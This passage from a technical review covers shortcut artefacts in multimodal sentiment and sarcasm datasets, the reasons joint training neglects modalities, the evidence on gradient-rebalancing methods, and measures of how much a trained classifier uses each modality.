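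The simplest baseline ignores the clip and always gives the same answer. It is useful for CMU-MOSEI, where most ratings are mild. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Invariant Sentiment Representation Learning*, calculate that 65.97% of CMU-MOSEI clips are rated between −1 and 1 on a scale from −3 to 3. Always answering 0 would therefore be within one point of the rating on about two thirds of the clips.

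Zhu and colleagues argue that this imbalance pushes models towards common sentiments and leaves them poorly trained on strong ones. A developer can't tell from the distribution which modality a model follows, or whether a particular model has learned to favour mild predictions. To test for the latter, the developer would need to compare the model's errors on mild and strong clips, and report its score alongside the score from always giving the same answer.

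The next step is to train a model on each modality alone. On MUStARD++, Ray and colleagues' text-only model reached an F1 of 69.2 when given the preceding dialogue, compared with 69.6 for text, audio and video together. A developer who reported only the 69.6 might give the impression that all three modalities mattered.

An unexpectedly good baseline can also point to an artefact. On MUStARD++R, Wang and colleagues' model scored 71.0 with text alone, 69.0 with audio and 70.0 with video. The video score is surprising, given that Ray and colleagues' video model scored only 60.0 on MUStARD++ with features from the same type of image network. Gurjar and Krishnaswamy's model, which used measurements of facial movement, gaze and head position, reached 0.54 on their variant of the dataset. The image network was trained to recognise objects in photographs, so its features may capture the show's set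 or an actor's appearance as well as the actor's expression. A small test set or a different training method could also explain the gap. Training a model on the same features to predict the show or the speaker would help to distinguish between these explanations.

*Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of text-only baselines. It covers intent detection, which means working out what a speaker is trying to do, such as thank, joke or complain, and uses two video datasets, MIntRec-1 with 20 intents and MIntRec2.0 with 30. On MIntRec-1, the text model BERT was correct on 70.8% of test clips. Four models that combined text with audio and video scored between 71.5% and 72.8%. Mistral-7B, a much larger language model that received only text, scored 82.9%.

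Mistral's lead is weaker evidence about the data than it seems, because it also reflects a better text model. The comparison with BERT is fairer, since the multimodal models had BERT-based text encoders. In that comparison, adding two modalities gained at most two percentage points, or about nine of the 445 test clips. But a strong text baseline doesn't mean that text is a shortcut. The words "thank you", for example, are usually good evidence that the speaker is thanking somebody.

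Mullick and colleagues also tried to remove the clips that could be classified from text alone. They trained BERT, the language model LLaMA-2-7B and a multimodal model with its audio and video blanked out, rotating the data so that each model was tested only on clips it had not trained on. They then discarded every clip that at least two of the three models classified correctly. This removed over 70% of MIntRec-1 and over half of MIntRec2.0. It also removed nearly all the examples of some intents, such as apologising, and they dropped those intents altogether.

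BERT's accuracy was 16.7% on the MIntRec-1 clips that remained after filtering and 67.6% on a random subset of the same size, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop. Much of the drop comes from the filter itself, which removed clips that BERT and similar models had classified correctly. The filter would also have kept clips with ambiguous or wrong labels, which nobody could be expected to classify correctly from any modality.

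GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, provides a cleaner comparison because it was not used in the filtering. On the full MIntRec2.0 test set, adding six video frames to the text made almost no difference to its accuracy, which was 41.8% with the frames and 42.1% without them. On the filtered set, the frames raised accuracy from 26.0% to 30.5%. This suggests that the filter kept a larger share of clips where the picture helps, though GPT-4o still misclassified most of the filtered clips.

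Three annotators who checked samples from both datasets reached a similar conclusion, judging that text alone was enough for more than 80% of the clips. They couldn't choose audio alone, but their answers are still useful because they don't depend on which clips are easy for BERT.

### Removing a suspected cue

Laughter was a likely cue in the sitcom clips from the start. Castro and colleagues used laughter-detection software to find rough boundaries for clips from *The Big Bang Theory*, then adjusted them using the subtitles. Wang and colleagues cut each clip to start at the beginning of the first word and stop at the end of the last, to remove the laughter that tends to follow sarcastic lines.

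Without laughter, the F1 of SpeechPrompt v2, a pre-trained speech model, fell from 73.47 to 43.59, and its accuracy fell from 78.33% to 63.03%. The results table lists accuracy under "precision". Together with the published recall, these figures fit a test set of about 120 clips on which the model never mistook a sincere line for sarcasm. It would then have found 36 of 62 sarcastic clips with laughter and 17 of 61 without. The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but it reflects a difference of about 19 clips.

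These F1 scores also seem to cover only the sarcastic class, which makes the drop look larger. If F1 were averaged over both classes, the same counts would give about 77 with laughter and 58 without.

Most multimodal models lost much less. Five earlier fusion models that Wang and colleagues tested on both versions dropped by about 0.6 to 3 points, even though some also lost character or emotion labels. So models could exploit the laughter, but those with access to the words made little use of it. Preprocessing may have helped in some earlier work. Ray and colleagues, for example, used software to separate voices from background noise and canned laughter.

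Cutting the clips may also have removed real evidence of sarcasm. A speaker may roll their eyes, sigh or hold a blank stare after the last word, and the new clip ends before any of that. The new clips also still include any laughter that overlaps the speech. The fall in SpeechPrompt v2's score therefore can't be attributed to the removal of laughter alone.

A few more tests would make the cause clearer. A developer could silence the laughter and leave the rest of the clip intact, or add laughter after sincere lines and see whether the model starts labeling them sarcastic. They could also train a classifier on only the sound after the last word. Finally, they could ask people to identify the sarcasm in the shortened clips. If people do so as easily as before, the cut probably didn't remove much that matters.

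It also helps to know how hard the two versions would be for a model that had never learned the cue. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) includes this comparison. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise five sounds, including applause, using one training set in which the applause clips also contained laughter and another in which they didn't. They then tested both classifiers on clips with and without laughter, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds. Each score below is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for everything else.

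| Target sound and extra sound | Trained without extra, tested without | Trained without extra, tested with | Trained with extra, tested with | Trained with extra, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Car, male speech | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Bird, wind | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
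| Dog, clock | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The liquid classifier trained on clips with female speech lost 27 points when the speech was absent. The one trained without speech did equally well on both test sets, so the clips without speech were no harder. The bird classifier trained with wind lost 18 points when the wind was absent, but even the one trained without wind did 8 points worse on those clips, so part of the drop came from harder clips rather than reliance on wind.

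The dog classifier showed no significant change, although all its training clips of dogs contained a clock. A correlation in the training set makes a shortcut possible, but a model may not learn it.

All of these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. Bolaños and colleagues also developed a way to find unsuspected cues. They mask short stretches of each recording to see which most affect the classifier's answer, then have six audio-language models describe those stretches. Another language model groups the descriptions, and a person reviews any that at least three of the six models support. This exposed three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned, including laughter. Wind appeared only as "continuous sound", and some descriptions were wrong, such as "explosion" for applause, so the reviewer still has to listen to the recordings.

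### A model designed for the cleaned data

Wang and colleagues paired MUStARD++R with a new fusion model, MCIB (Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck). It handles the modalities in pairs, with one as the main modality and the other as support. For each pair, an encoder compresses the main modality, x_p, into a vector b. Training tries to minimise

I(x_p; b) − λ I(b; y | x_a)

where y is the label, x_a is the supporting modality and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. I(x_p; b) is small when b discards most details of the main modality. I(b; y | x_a) is large when b helps to predict the label beyond what the supporting modality already reveals. The weight λ sets the balance between discarding and keeping information.

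Neither quantity is practical to calculate exactly, so the model approximates both. It penalises differences between b's distribution and a standard normal distribution, and rewards correct predictions from b and the supporting modality together. Each modality is the main one in one of three pairs, and the model joins the three compressed vectors to make its prediction.

MCIB reached an F1 of 75.64 on MUStARD++R, compared with 70.42 for the best earlier fusion model. Much of that lead may come from its features rather than from how it combines them. MCIB aligns the audio and video with individual words, and without this step its score fell to 71.19. The test set also seems small enough that one clip changes accuracy by about 0.8 points.

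MCIB scored 76.85 on the original MUStARD++, so removing the shortcuts lowered its score by 1.2 points. One of the earlier models lost the same amount and another lost only 0.6, so the scores don't show that MCIB relies less on shortcuts than other fusion models. Its training objective gives no particular reason to expect it to rely on them less, either. If laughter predicts the label in the training set, the objective rewards keeping it, just as it rewards keeping a sarcastic tone of voice.

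## Why joint training comes to rely on one modality, and whether rebalancing helps

In joint training, one model learns from all the modalities at once, and it can favour one and neglect the rest even when the training set has no obvious shortcut. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from CREMA-D, a collection of 7,442 short clips of actors speaking, with six emotion labels. A model trained on the faces alone was right 75.9% of the time, one trained on the voices alone 62.6%, and one trained on both only 61.1%. The joint model had hardly learned to use the faces, although they were the better evidence. When the researchers isolated the face's contribution to that model's output, it was right 22.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among six labels.

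*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) calls this problem modality collapse and cites reports of it across many kinds of fusion.

### How one modality can leave the others little to learn from

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, analyse the simplest design, in which a linear output layer receives the joined features. Their example uses sound and pictures, but the mathematics is the same for text and voice. The layer computes a score for each label:

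f = W_text φ_text + W_audio φ_audio + b

Here φ_text and φ_audio are the vectors that the two encoders produce, W_text and W_audio are weights, and b is a constant for each label. The model converts the scores into probabilities, p. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss L, which is large when the correct label has a low probability. The gradient determines the direction and size of each step. For the voice encoder's parameters, θ_audio, the gradient on one clip is

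∂L/∂θ_audio = (p − y)ᵀ W_audio ∂φ_audio/∂θ_audio

where y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The text affects this gradient only through p − y, the error of the combined prediction. Once the text is enough for a confident, correct prediction, that error is close to zero, and so is the voice encoder's gradient.

Suppose there are two labels and the model has learned nothing yet, so it gives the correct one a probability of 50% and the error is 0.5. If the text encoder learns enough to raise the probability to 98%, the error falls to 0.02, and the voice encoder's gradient becomes 25 times smaller. In a model trained on the voice alone, the error would still be 0.5.

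Conflict cases are an exception. If the words point firmly to the wrong label, the model may give the correct one a probability of only 2%, which leaves an error of 0.98. If 5 in every 100 clips were like this, they would account for 72% of the remaining error, and the voice encoder could learn from them. But a large network can also eliminate that error by memorising the words of those clips.

A small gradient also doesn't make the imbalance permanent. If the encoders are fixed and only the linear output layer learns, the loss has no local minima worse than the global one, so with enough training the model should reach the best combination whichever modality it learned first. If the model still underuses a modality, there must be another cause, such as memorisation, early stopping, or encoders that are still learning. There are three theories about what that cause is.

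### Greedy learning

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it can learn from fastest, and then stops learning to use the others. They call this the greedy learner hypothesis.

Their networks have one branch per modality, with links that let each branch use information from the other. Each branch makes a prediction, and the network averages the two. To measure reliance, the researchers cut the links by replacing the other modality's contribution with its average over the training set. If A(f₀) is the accuracy of the branch for modality m₀ with the links intact, and A(f₀′) is its accuracy without them, the conditional utilisation rate of the other modality, m₁, is

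u(m₁|m₀) = (A(f₀) − A(f₀′)) / A(f₀)

The rate is the fraction of its accuracy that a branch loses when its links to the other branch are removed, so a branch that falls from 80% to 60% gives a rate of 0.25. In one network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and a depth camera, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information (a rate of 0.63 for depth), while the depth branch lost only 1% without the colour information (a rate of 0.01 for colour).

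Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement with different learning rates and random starting weights. The average gap between the two measured rates was about 0.3 across 80 networks for recognising digits, 0.1 across 27 for three-dimensional objects and 0.4 across 60 for gestures. When both inputs were copies of the same modality, the average gap was close to zero. The network design therefore did not consistently favour one input, although individual networks could still rely more on one copy.

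Each example in the digit task had a grey image and a coloured one, and the colour was a deliberate shortcut that predicted the digit well in the training set but poorly in the validation set. A network trained on the grey images alone scored 99.1%, but one trained on both scored 45.3%. The researchers then tracked how quickly the network was learning from each modality and added training steps for the slower one, which raised the score to 91.0%. The grey branch alone reached 99.2%, so the extra steps had repaired its encoder, but the colour branch still counted for half of the final average.

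Accuracy rose much less on the other tasks, from 90.1% to 91.4% on objects and from 79.8% to 80.2% on gestures, where the change was smaller than the variation between runs. These networks add up a separate loss for each branch instead of sharing one loss, so the gradient argument above doesn't apply to them directly. A branch can still underuse its own modality because the links give it an easier way to reduce its loss.

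### Modality competition

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove that joint training can fail in a simplified network with a single shared loss. They assume that every label has its own feature in each modality. In most examples the feature is strong, but in a small fraction it is too weak to identify the label. The network has two encoders, each with one layer of neurons that start with small random weights. It adds the encoders' outputs, and its final layer is fixed.

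In the first phase of training, the neurons barely respond to anything. Γ measures how closely an encoder's best neuron matches the feature for a label. At each step, Γ grows by an amount roughly proportional to Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3, so a neuron with a small lead grows disproportionately faster. Suppose q = 3, the signals are equally strong, and the text neuron starts at 0.010 and the voice neuron at 0.009, a lead of about 10%. When the text neuron reaches 1, the voice neuron has only reached about 0.08, a twelvefold difference.

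In the second phase, the winning modality's neurons respond strongly and the loss falls. Because the error is shrinking, the losing modality stays close to its starting point until training has nearly finished. The network classifies every training example correctly, but it may have learned only one modality's feature for a given label.

The joint model's test error is therefore close to a weighted average of the two single-modality errors. If text alone were wrong on 4% of clips and voice alone on 10%, and the joint model learned text for 80% of labels and voice for the rest, it would be wrong on about 5.2%, which is worse than text alone. If weak examples occurred independently in the two modalities, a model that had learned both for every label could in principle be wrong on as few as 0.4%.

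Joint training is more likely to rely on the modality with the stronger signal, but it can by chance rely on the weaker one, and the modality it relies on can differ from label to label. When Huang and colleagues trained a model to classify products from pictures and text, the jointly trained picture encoder scored zero on some labels that a picture-only model had classified reasonably well.

### An early single-modality phase

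*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) draws on another theory, Zhang, Latham and Saxe's theory of deep linear networks. These networks multiply the input by several layers of weights with no non-linear step in between, so their training is simple enough to analyse exactly.

In the simplest case, each modality passes through two weights in a row, both close to zero at the start. Neither weight can grow quickly while the other is tiny, so the network seems to ignore the modality for a long time and then learns it abruptly. This delay is roughly inversely proportional to the modality's correlation with the label. If the correlation is 0.6 for text and 0.2 for voice, the network takes about three times as long to learn voice.

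Overlap between the modalities extends the delay. Suppose text and voice also have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. Once the network has learned the text, the text already accounts for 0.12 of the voice's correlation with the label, leaving 0.08 to drive further learning. The network then takes about six times as long to learn the voice as it took to learn the text, and in the interval it is effectively a text-only model.

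The network eventually learns to use the voice if training continues and some error remains. But if it has enough parameters to memorise the training set from the text first, its bias towards text can become permanent. Combining the modalities at a deeper layer lengthens the phase in which the network learns from only one of them.

In this theory, neglect is a delay that may become permanent, whereas in Huang and colleagues' model, a chance early advantage can permanently decide which modality is neglected. Wu and colleagues attribute neglect to learning speed, which need not match how informative a modality is. On CREMA-D, the joint model neglected the more accurate modality, which fits an explanation based on speed or chance better than one based on informativeness.

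Other experiments support the idea that early training matters. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports critical periods even with stereo images, where both inputs are equally informative. In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), blurring the images early in training reduced performance, and longer training did not restore it. However, the 2022 paper also warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks do not transfer to the deep networks used in practice. Huang and colleagues' proof uses a shallow network of this kind, so it shows how competition can arise but can't be used to predict which modality a particular classifier will neglect.

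### Changing the gradients or the loss

The best-known remedy is OGM-GE (on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalisation enhancement), from Peng and colleagues. It slows the encoder of whichever modality is ahead. For each batch of training examples, the method estimates the probability that each modality alone would give the correct label, using only that modality's part of the scores and half of the constant b. If S_text and S_audio are the totals over the batch, the update for the text encoder is

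ρ = S_text / S_audio

k = 1 − tanh(αρ) if ρ > 1, otherwise k = 1

θ_text ← θ_text − η(k g + h)

where g is the ordinary gradient, η is the learning rate, α sets the strength of the correction, and h is random noise with about the same spread as the natural variation in g between batches. The voice encoder follows the same rule with the ratio inverted.

If the average probability is 0.8 for text and 0.4 for voice, and α is 0.5, then ρ is 2 and k is 0.24. The text encoder takes steps about a quarter of their usual size, apart from the noise. The voice encoder keeps a multiplier of 1, but it benefits because the combined error stays large for longer. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), which describes a later version, notes that this modulation slows training overall.

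The rule's correction starts abruptly. With α at 0.5, a modality that is only just ahead has its gradient cut to 54% of its full size. Two equally strong modalities could therefore alternate between full and roughly half-sized steps as small differences between batches change which one is ahead.

OGM-GE, which slows learning in the stronger modality and adds noise, raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 51.7% to 61.9%. Slowing the stronger modality without the noise gave 59.0%, while adding the noise to ordinary training gave 60.2%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from noise that reduced overfitting. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that even with OGM-GE, the encoders in the joint model did not surpass the best ones trained alone.

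AGM (adaptive gradient modulation), from Li and colleagues, can handle more than two modalities and more complex kinds of fusion. It runs the model with some modalities blanked out to estimate each one's contribution. With two modalities, the text's contribution is half of

(output with both) − (output with voice only) + (output with text only)

AGM then measures each modality's strength relative to the others, compares it with a running average of that measure, and slows a modality that is further ahead than usual. It doesn't try to make all modalities equally strong. The paper's main text and its algorithm define strength with opposite signs, which matters for implementation because only the algorithm's version slows the stronger modality.

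On CREMA-D, AGM raised accuracy from 61.1% to 78.5% with late fusion and from 61.9% to 81.5% with early fusion. The late-fusion result is only 2.6 points above the face-only model, so most of that gain came from recovering evidence that joint training had left unused.

Other methods change the loss. PMR (prototypical modal rebalance) computes a typical feature vector for each label, uses the distances from these vectors to judge which modality has learned less, and reweights the loss accordingly. ReconBoost trains the encoders in turn and adds a loss term that encourages each one to correct the others' errors.

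*A Conflict-Aware Penalty and Statistical Loss Framework for Balancing Modalities* (Dai, Liang and Mai, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method for sentiment analysis. The method adds a penalty when the modality with the smaller prediction error also has the larger gradient. "Conflict" in the title refers to this condition, not to clips whose modalities contradict each other. The full model scored 89.3% on CMU-MOSI, compared with 85.3% for the baseline.

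That gain is hard to attribute to the penalty. A model with only a different addition, a loss that matches the encoders' statistics to those of their inputs, reached 88.1%. Adding the penalty to another partial model lowered its score from 88.2% to 83.1%. The gradient corrections also compare only voice and face, so they don't directly limit learning from text.

### A controlled comparison on sentiment data

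Kaffeza and colleagues tested OGM, OGM-GE, AGM, PMR, ReconBoost and ACC, a variant of OGM that speeds up the weaker modality instead of slowing the stronger one, under the same conditions. Every model used fixed features: BERT for text and standard measurements of the voice and face. A small recurrent network processed each modality, and a shared classifier received the joined outputs. The task had three sentiment classes on CMU-MOSI and seven on CMU-MOSEI.

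They tuned the learning rate for each method and averaged accuracy over five random seeds. They compared the methods with plain concatenation (ordinary joint training on joined features) and with a model whose encoders were trained separately before joint training. The table gives the accuracy of plain concatenation and, for everything else, the difference from it in percentage points.

| Training method | MOSI, voice and face | MOSEI, voice and face | MOSI, text and face | MOSEI, text and face |
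|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concatenation | 54.93% | 32.55% | 74.35% | 43.99% |
| OGM | −1.63 | +0.12 | +0.69 | +0.16 |
| OGM-GE | −2.45 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
| ACC | −2.54 | +0.01 | +0.32 | +0.13 |
| AGM | −1.20 | +0.16 | +0.26 | +0.16 |
| PMR | −3.41 | −0.11 | +1.16 | +0.30 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.59 | +0.44 | +0.79 |
| Separate training first | −3.47 | 0.00 | +1.37 | +1.23 |

No balancing method beat plain concatenation in all four comparisons. With text and face, five of the six methods did slightly better than concatenation on both datasets, but separate training did better still. With all three modalities, ReconBoost scored 0.22 points higher than concatenation on CMU-MOSI and 0.04 lower on CMU-MOSEI. Kaffeza and colleagues give no standard deviations for these results, so it is unclear which of the small differences would appear again in another five runs.

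The columns for voice and face provide little evidence about balancing, because those models may have learned almost nothing. In a related two-label test on CMU-MOSI, every way of weighting voice and face scored exactly 42.23%, even when the researchers chose the weights using the test labels. The model probably gave the same answer for every clip. If so, always giving the opposite answer would have scored 57.77%.

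Changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates, also changed the results. On CMU-MOSEI with text and face, ReconBoost scored 0.79 points above plain concatenation with the Adam optimiser, but 0.09 points below it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser. Kaffeza and colleagues conclude that favourable optimiser settings explain much of the apparent benefit of balancing. But this comparison covers only ReconBoost, and its margin was better with Adam partly because plain concatenation scored lower, at 43.99% compared with 44.46% with SGD.

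Using Adam in the main comparison may also have put OGM and AGM at a disadvantage. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If a method multiplies the text encoder's gradient by a constant 0.24 before that step, the division largely cancels the change, so only changes in the multiplier over time have much effect. Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since OGM-GE gained 10.2 points on CREMA-D with SGD but only 4.9 with Adam.

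Another possible explanation for the strong results of separate training is that sentiment clips, such as those in CMU-MOSI, may contain little synergistic information for it to miss. If so, separate training could still be a poor choice for sarcasm. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) varied how long audio and video encoders trained alone before joint training, and found that a moderate amount gave the most synergistic information, while more did not always help. By contrast, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* argues that separately trained encoders fail to capture such information, and recommends training on all modalities from the start.

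### Learning quickly and being useful

Kaffeza and colleagues criticise balancing methods for relying on losses and gradients, which show how quickly a model fits its training data from a modality but not how much that modality will help on new data. A modality can have a low training loss because it contains good evidence, or because the model has memorised the examples or found a shortcut. Slowing down learning from that modality helps only in the last two cases.

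One test used artificial data in which the model could learn from one modality faster than from the other. When the fast modality contained real evidence about the label, the rebalancing method OGM-GE reduced test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4%. In another version, the fast modality predicted the label perfectly during training but not in the test, while the slower one remained informative. OGM-GE was right to suppress the fast modality strongly here too, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

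Wu and colleagues had more success with their coloured digits, where extra training steps for the slower modality doubled the score. This may be partly because OGM-GE only slows the fast modality, which can still reduce the shared loss to zero. Wu and colleagues' network has a separate loss for each branch, and their extra steps block the easy information from reaching the branch that needs to learn. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, but slowing a shortcut may not be enough if the model can still finish learning it.

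Another artificial task required both modalities. A hidden bit determined which modality held the answer for each example, and the model could find that bit only by comparing the two. Either modality alone gave close to 50% accuracy, while ordinary fusion reached 88%. Adding OGM lowered fusion accuracy to 76%. Both modalities had the same training loss, so there was no imbalance to correct. The correction's abrupt start probably lowered accuracy further, because even a trivial lead by one modality would trigger a large correction.

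A modality's loss also doesn't show whether its errors overlap with those of the others. If voice and face classifiers are wrong equally often, but the voice classifier is right on the clips where the words mislead, voice is the more useful addition to a text model. Researchers who combined sound with lip movements for speech recognition faced a similar problem in the 1990s. They found that how well each stream fitted a statistical model was a poor guide to how much weight to give it, and had more success choosing weights that directly reduced classification errors.

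Kaffeza and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using held-out data to decide how much weight to give each modality. Their first test, however, offers little support for applying a single weighting to every clip. For text and face on CMU-MOSI, weights chosen on validation data scored 79.9%, weights derived from training loss 80.0%, and the best possible fixed weights 80.2%. Better measurement could therefore have raised the validation-based score by at most 0.3 percentage points.

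### What the comparison leaves open

Defenders of balancing can reply that the models were small and used fixed features. On CREMA-D, joint training failed while large image networks were learning to interpret faces and sound. With fixed features, much of that learning has already happened or can't happen at all. For example, changing the gradients can't recover a slight smirk that the face measurements leave out.

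Results from a larger model are slightly more favourable. Li and colleagues applied AGM to a transformer, a more powerful type of network, that used text and voice from CMU-MOSEI. Accuracy rose from 80.9%, the same as a text-only model, to 81.8%. Multimodal large language models may behave differently again, partly because one modality can supply far more tokens than another.

A more serious limitation is that all these scores are averages over the whole test set, which can hide how a model handles the few conflict cases. A method could even raise average accuracy by making the model rely more on the words. Kaffeza and colleagues' results are good evidence that balancing small sentiment models is unlikely to raise average accuracy, but they don't show whether it helps when words and voice contradict each other.

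### Whether balance is the right aim

If text is the best evidence, a model that gives all modalities equal influence will make worse predictions. Suppose text and voice each give an estimate of sentiment, with unrelated errors whose variances are 1 for text and 4 for voice. A plain average of the two has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using text alone. Weights of 0.8 for text and 0.2 for voice reduce the variance to 0.8, so adding voice helps, but only if its weight is small.

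Li and colleagues also found that AGM worked better with its running average as the target than with equal contributions from all modalities. On CMU-MOSEI, AGM raised the accuracy of the text's contribution from 73.6% to 79.4%, while the accuracy of the voice's contribution stayed at 73.1%. So although AGM is meant to balance the modalities, it improved the model mainly by making better use of the text. On CREMA-D, it shifted the model towards the face, which was also the more informative modality there.

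Well-trained encoders are therefore a better goal than equal influence. To check whether joint training has produced a poor voice encoder, a developer can freeze that encoder, train a new output layer on top, and compare the result with a voice-only model. Peng and colleagues ran this test on a large collection of everyday sounds and found that both the audio and video encoders from joint training were worse than those trained alone. Where there is such a gap, rebalancing or separate training could help. If there is no gap and the voice is still weak, the developer probably needs better features or different data.

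Even a model with good encoders and sensible average weights can give too much weight to misleading words. For CMU-MOSI with all three modalities, Kaffeza and colleagues calculated that the best fixed weights would score 79.9%, while the best weights for each clip would score 88.6%. The second figure overstates what is achievable, because those weights are chosen using the correct label. Someone who knew the label could also find a correct answer among three independent coin tosses 87.5% of the time. A real classifier would have to judge from the clip alone when to trust the voice over the words, perhaps by using the disagreement between them.

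## Measuring how much a trained classifier uses each modality

A classifier can have a good voice encoder and still make little use of the voice. To measure how much a trained classifier uses an input, researchers change that input and record how the classifier's output changes. Their methods differ mainly in what they substitute for the original input and in whether they track accuracy or the classifier's score.

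Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a clip a score of 1.8, where any score above zero means "positive". A developer replaces the text, the audio or both, and records the new scores.

| What the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text and original audio | 1.8 |
| Original text, substitute audio | 1.5 |
| Substitute text, original audio | −1.0 |
| Substitutes for both | −2.0 |

Relative to the last row, restoring the text raises the score by 3.5 and restoring the audio raises it by 1.0. If these effects were additive, restoring both would give −2.0 + 3.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. The actual score is 1.8, so the interaction is −0.7. A negative interaction can arise when a warm voice repeats what the words already make clear.

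### Removing a modality

The simplest measure compares the classifier's score on the full input with its score when one modality is removed. In the example, the score falls by 2.8 without the text and by 0.3 without the audio. The audio contributes 1.0 when the text is missing, so its apparent importance depends on which other modalities are present. If the developer counts only right and wrong answers, the audio seems to have no effect, because the score is positive both with it (1.8) and without it (1.5), and the predicted class stays the same.

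When a modality is removed, something has to replace it, such as silence, zeros or a learned placeholder. The classifier may never have received such an input in training, so its accuracy can drop because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. One precaution is to try several substitutes. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a study on predicting how long brain-tumour patients survive, uses the dataset average and checks the results against those from zeros and randomly shuffled values.

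Placeholders can also receive credit. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls this "phantom attribution", meaning credit for an input that carries no observed information. For example, if the camera was off, a measure could still report a contribution from the video.

A drop in accuracy when a modality is removed may also reflect the task more than the model. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) tested LXMERT, a network that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy was 31% without the picture and 8% without the question. The question usually reveals what kind of answer to give, such as a number, so removing it would lower almost any model's accuracy.

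Removing a modality from a trained model is different from retraining the model without it, a distinction *Lluna* (2026) also makes. A model retrained on text alone can learn to get more from the words than the original did. Comparing the two models' accuracy therefore shows how much the voice adds to the accuracy that is achievable, but not how much the original model used it.

### Shuffling a modality between clips

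Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, replaced the missing modality with the same modality from another randomly chosen example. The substitute is then at least real data. For audio, the score is

P(audio) = (accuracy with original audio − accuracy with shuffled audio) / Z

There are two choices for Z. One is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which helps when comparing tasks. The other is the model's own accuracy, which helps when comparing models on the same task.

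The choice of Z can change the score a lot. Suppose a test set is half positive and half negative, and a classifier that follows only the voice is always right. After shuffling, half the clips have a voice with the correct sentiment, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The first choice of Z gives a score of 100% and the second gives 50%, although the classifier uses only the voice.

Gat and colleagues used the measure to find an artefact in SocialIQ, a dataset in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is correct. Their model was right 67.4% of the time. Shuffling the videos lowered this to 64.4%, while shuffling the answers lowered it to 57.1%, the same as always choosing the more common label. A model trained on the answers alone reached 68.7%. Correct answers tended to be more positive in tone, and an off-the-shelf sentiment tool that wasn't trained on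 the dataset scored 66.7%.

Shuffling also breaks the link between modalities, so a Perceptual Score partly measures how strongly they are correlated in the dataset. *SHAPE* (2022) makes this criticism and adds that replacements from the same class and from other classes can have opposite effects that cancel out. It therefore shuffles within and between classes separately. Both kinds of shuffling can still produce implausible clips, such as a man's face with a woman's voice.

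Parcalabescu and Frank object to any use of accuracy to measure a modality's contribution. If a model answers wrongly both before and after the picture changes, the picture's measured contribution is zero, even though the model may have made the first mistake by misreading the picture.

### Testing whether the modalities interact

A classifier might use both words and voice but simply add up their separate effects. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection) to test for this. It runs the model on every combination of the two modalities in a test set, including pairs that never occurred together. For text t and audio a from the same clip, the additive prediction is

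average score for t with every audio track + average score for a with every text − average score over all pairs

Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive model approximates the original with lower squared error over those pairs. In the four-score example, if we treat the original and substitute inputs as two texts and two audio tracks, the additive model's score is 1.65 + 0.40 − 0.075 = 1.975. The actual score of 1.8 is 0.175 lower, a quarter of the interaction.

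The developer then compares the accuracy of the additive predictions with that of the original model. On questions about pictures, where the answer depends on both inputs, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on six of seven tasks with social media posts, removing the interactions had almost no effect on performance. In one test of sentiment on Twitter, the best model scored 80.9% and its additive version 80.7%, while a separately trained linear model scored 76.1%. The best model's advantage over the linear model therefore came mostly from learning more from each modality separately, although someone who compared only the two trained models might have credited it to interactions.

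Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022) extended the calculation to text, audio and video in *Beyond Additive Fusion*. For 500 clips, it requires 250,000 predictions with two modalities and 125 million with three, so the team also built a model with separate parts for single modalities, pairs and all three together. The parts for pairs and triples learn to correct the errors left by the single-modality predictions. Deleting those parts lowered the model's average performance across sentiment, emotion and intent tasks only from 0.599 to 0.587.

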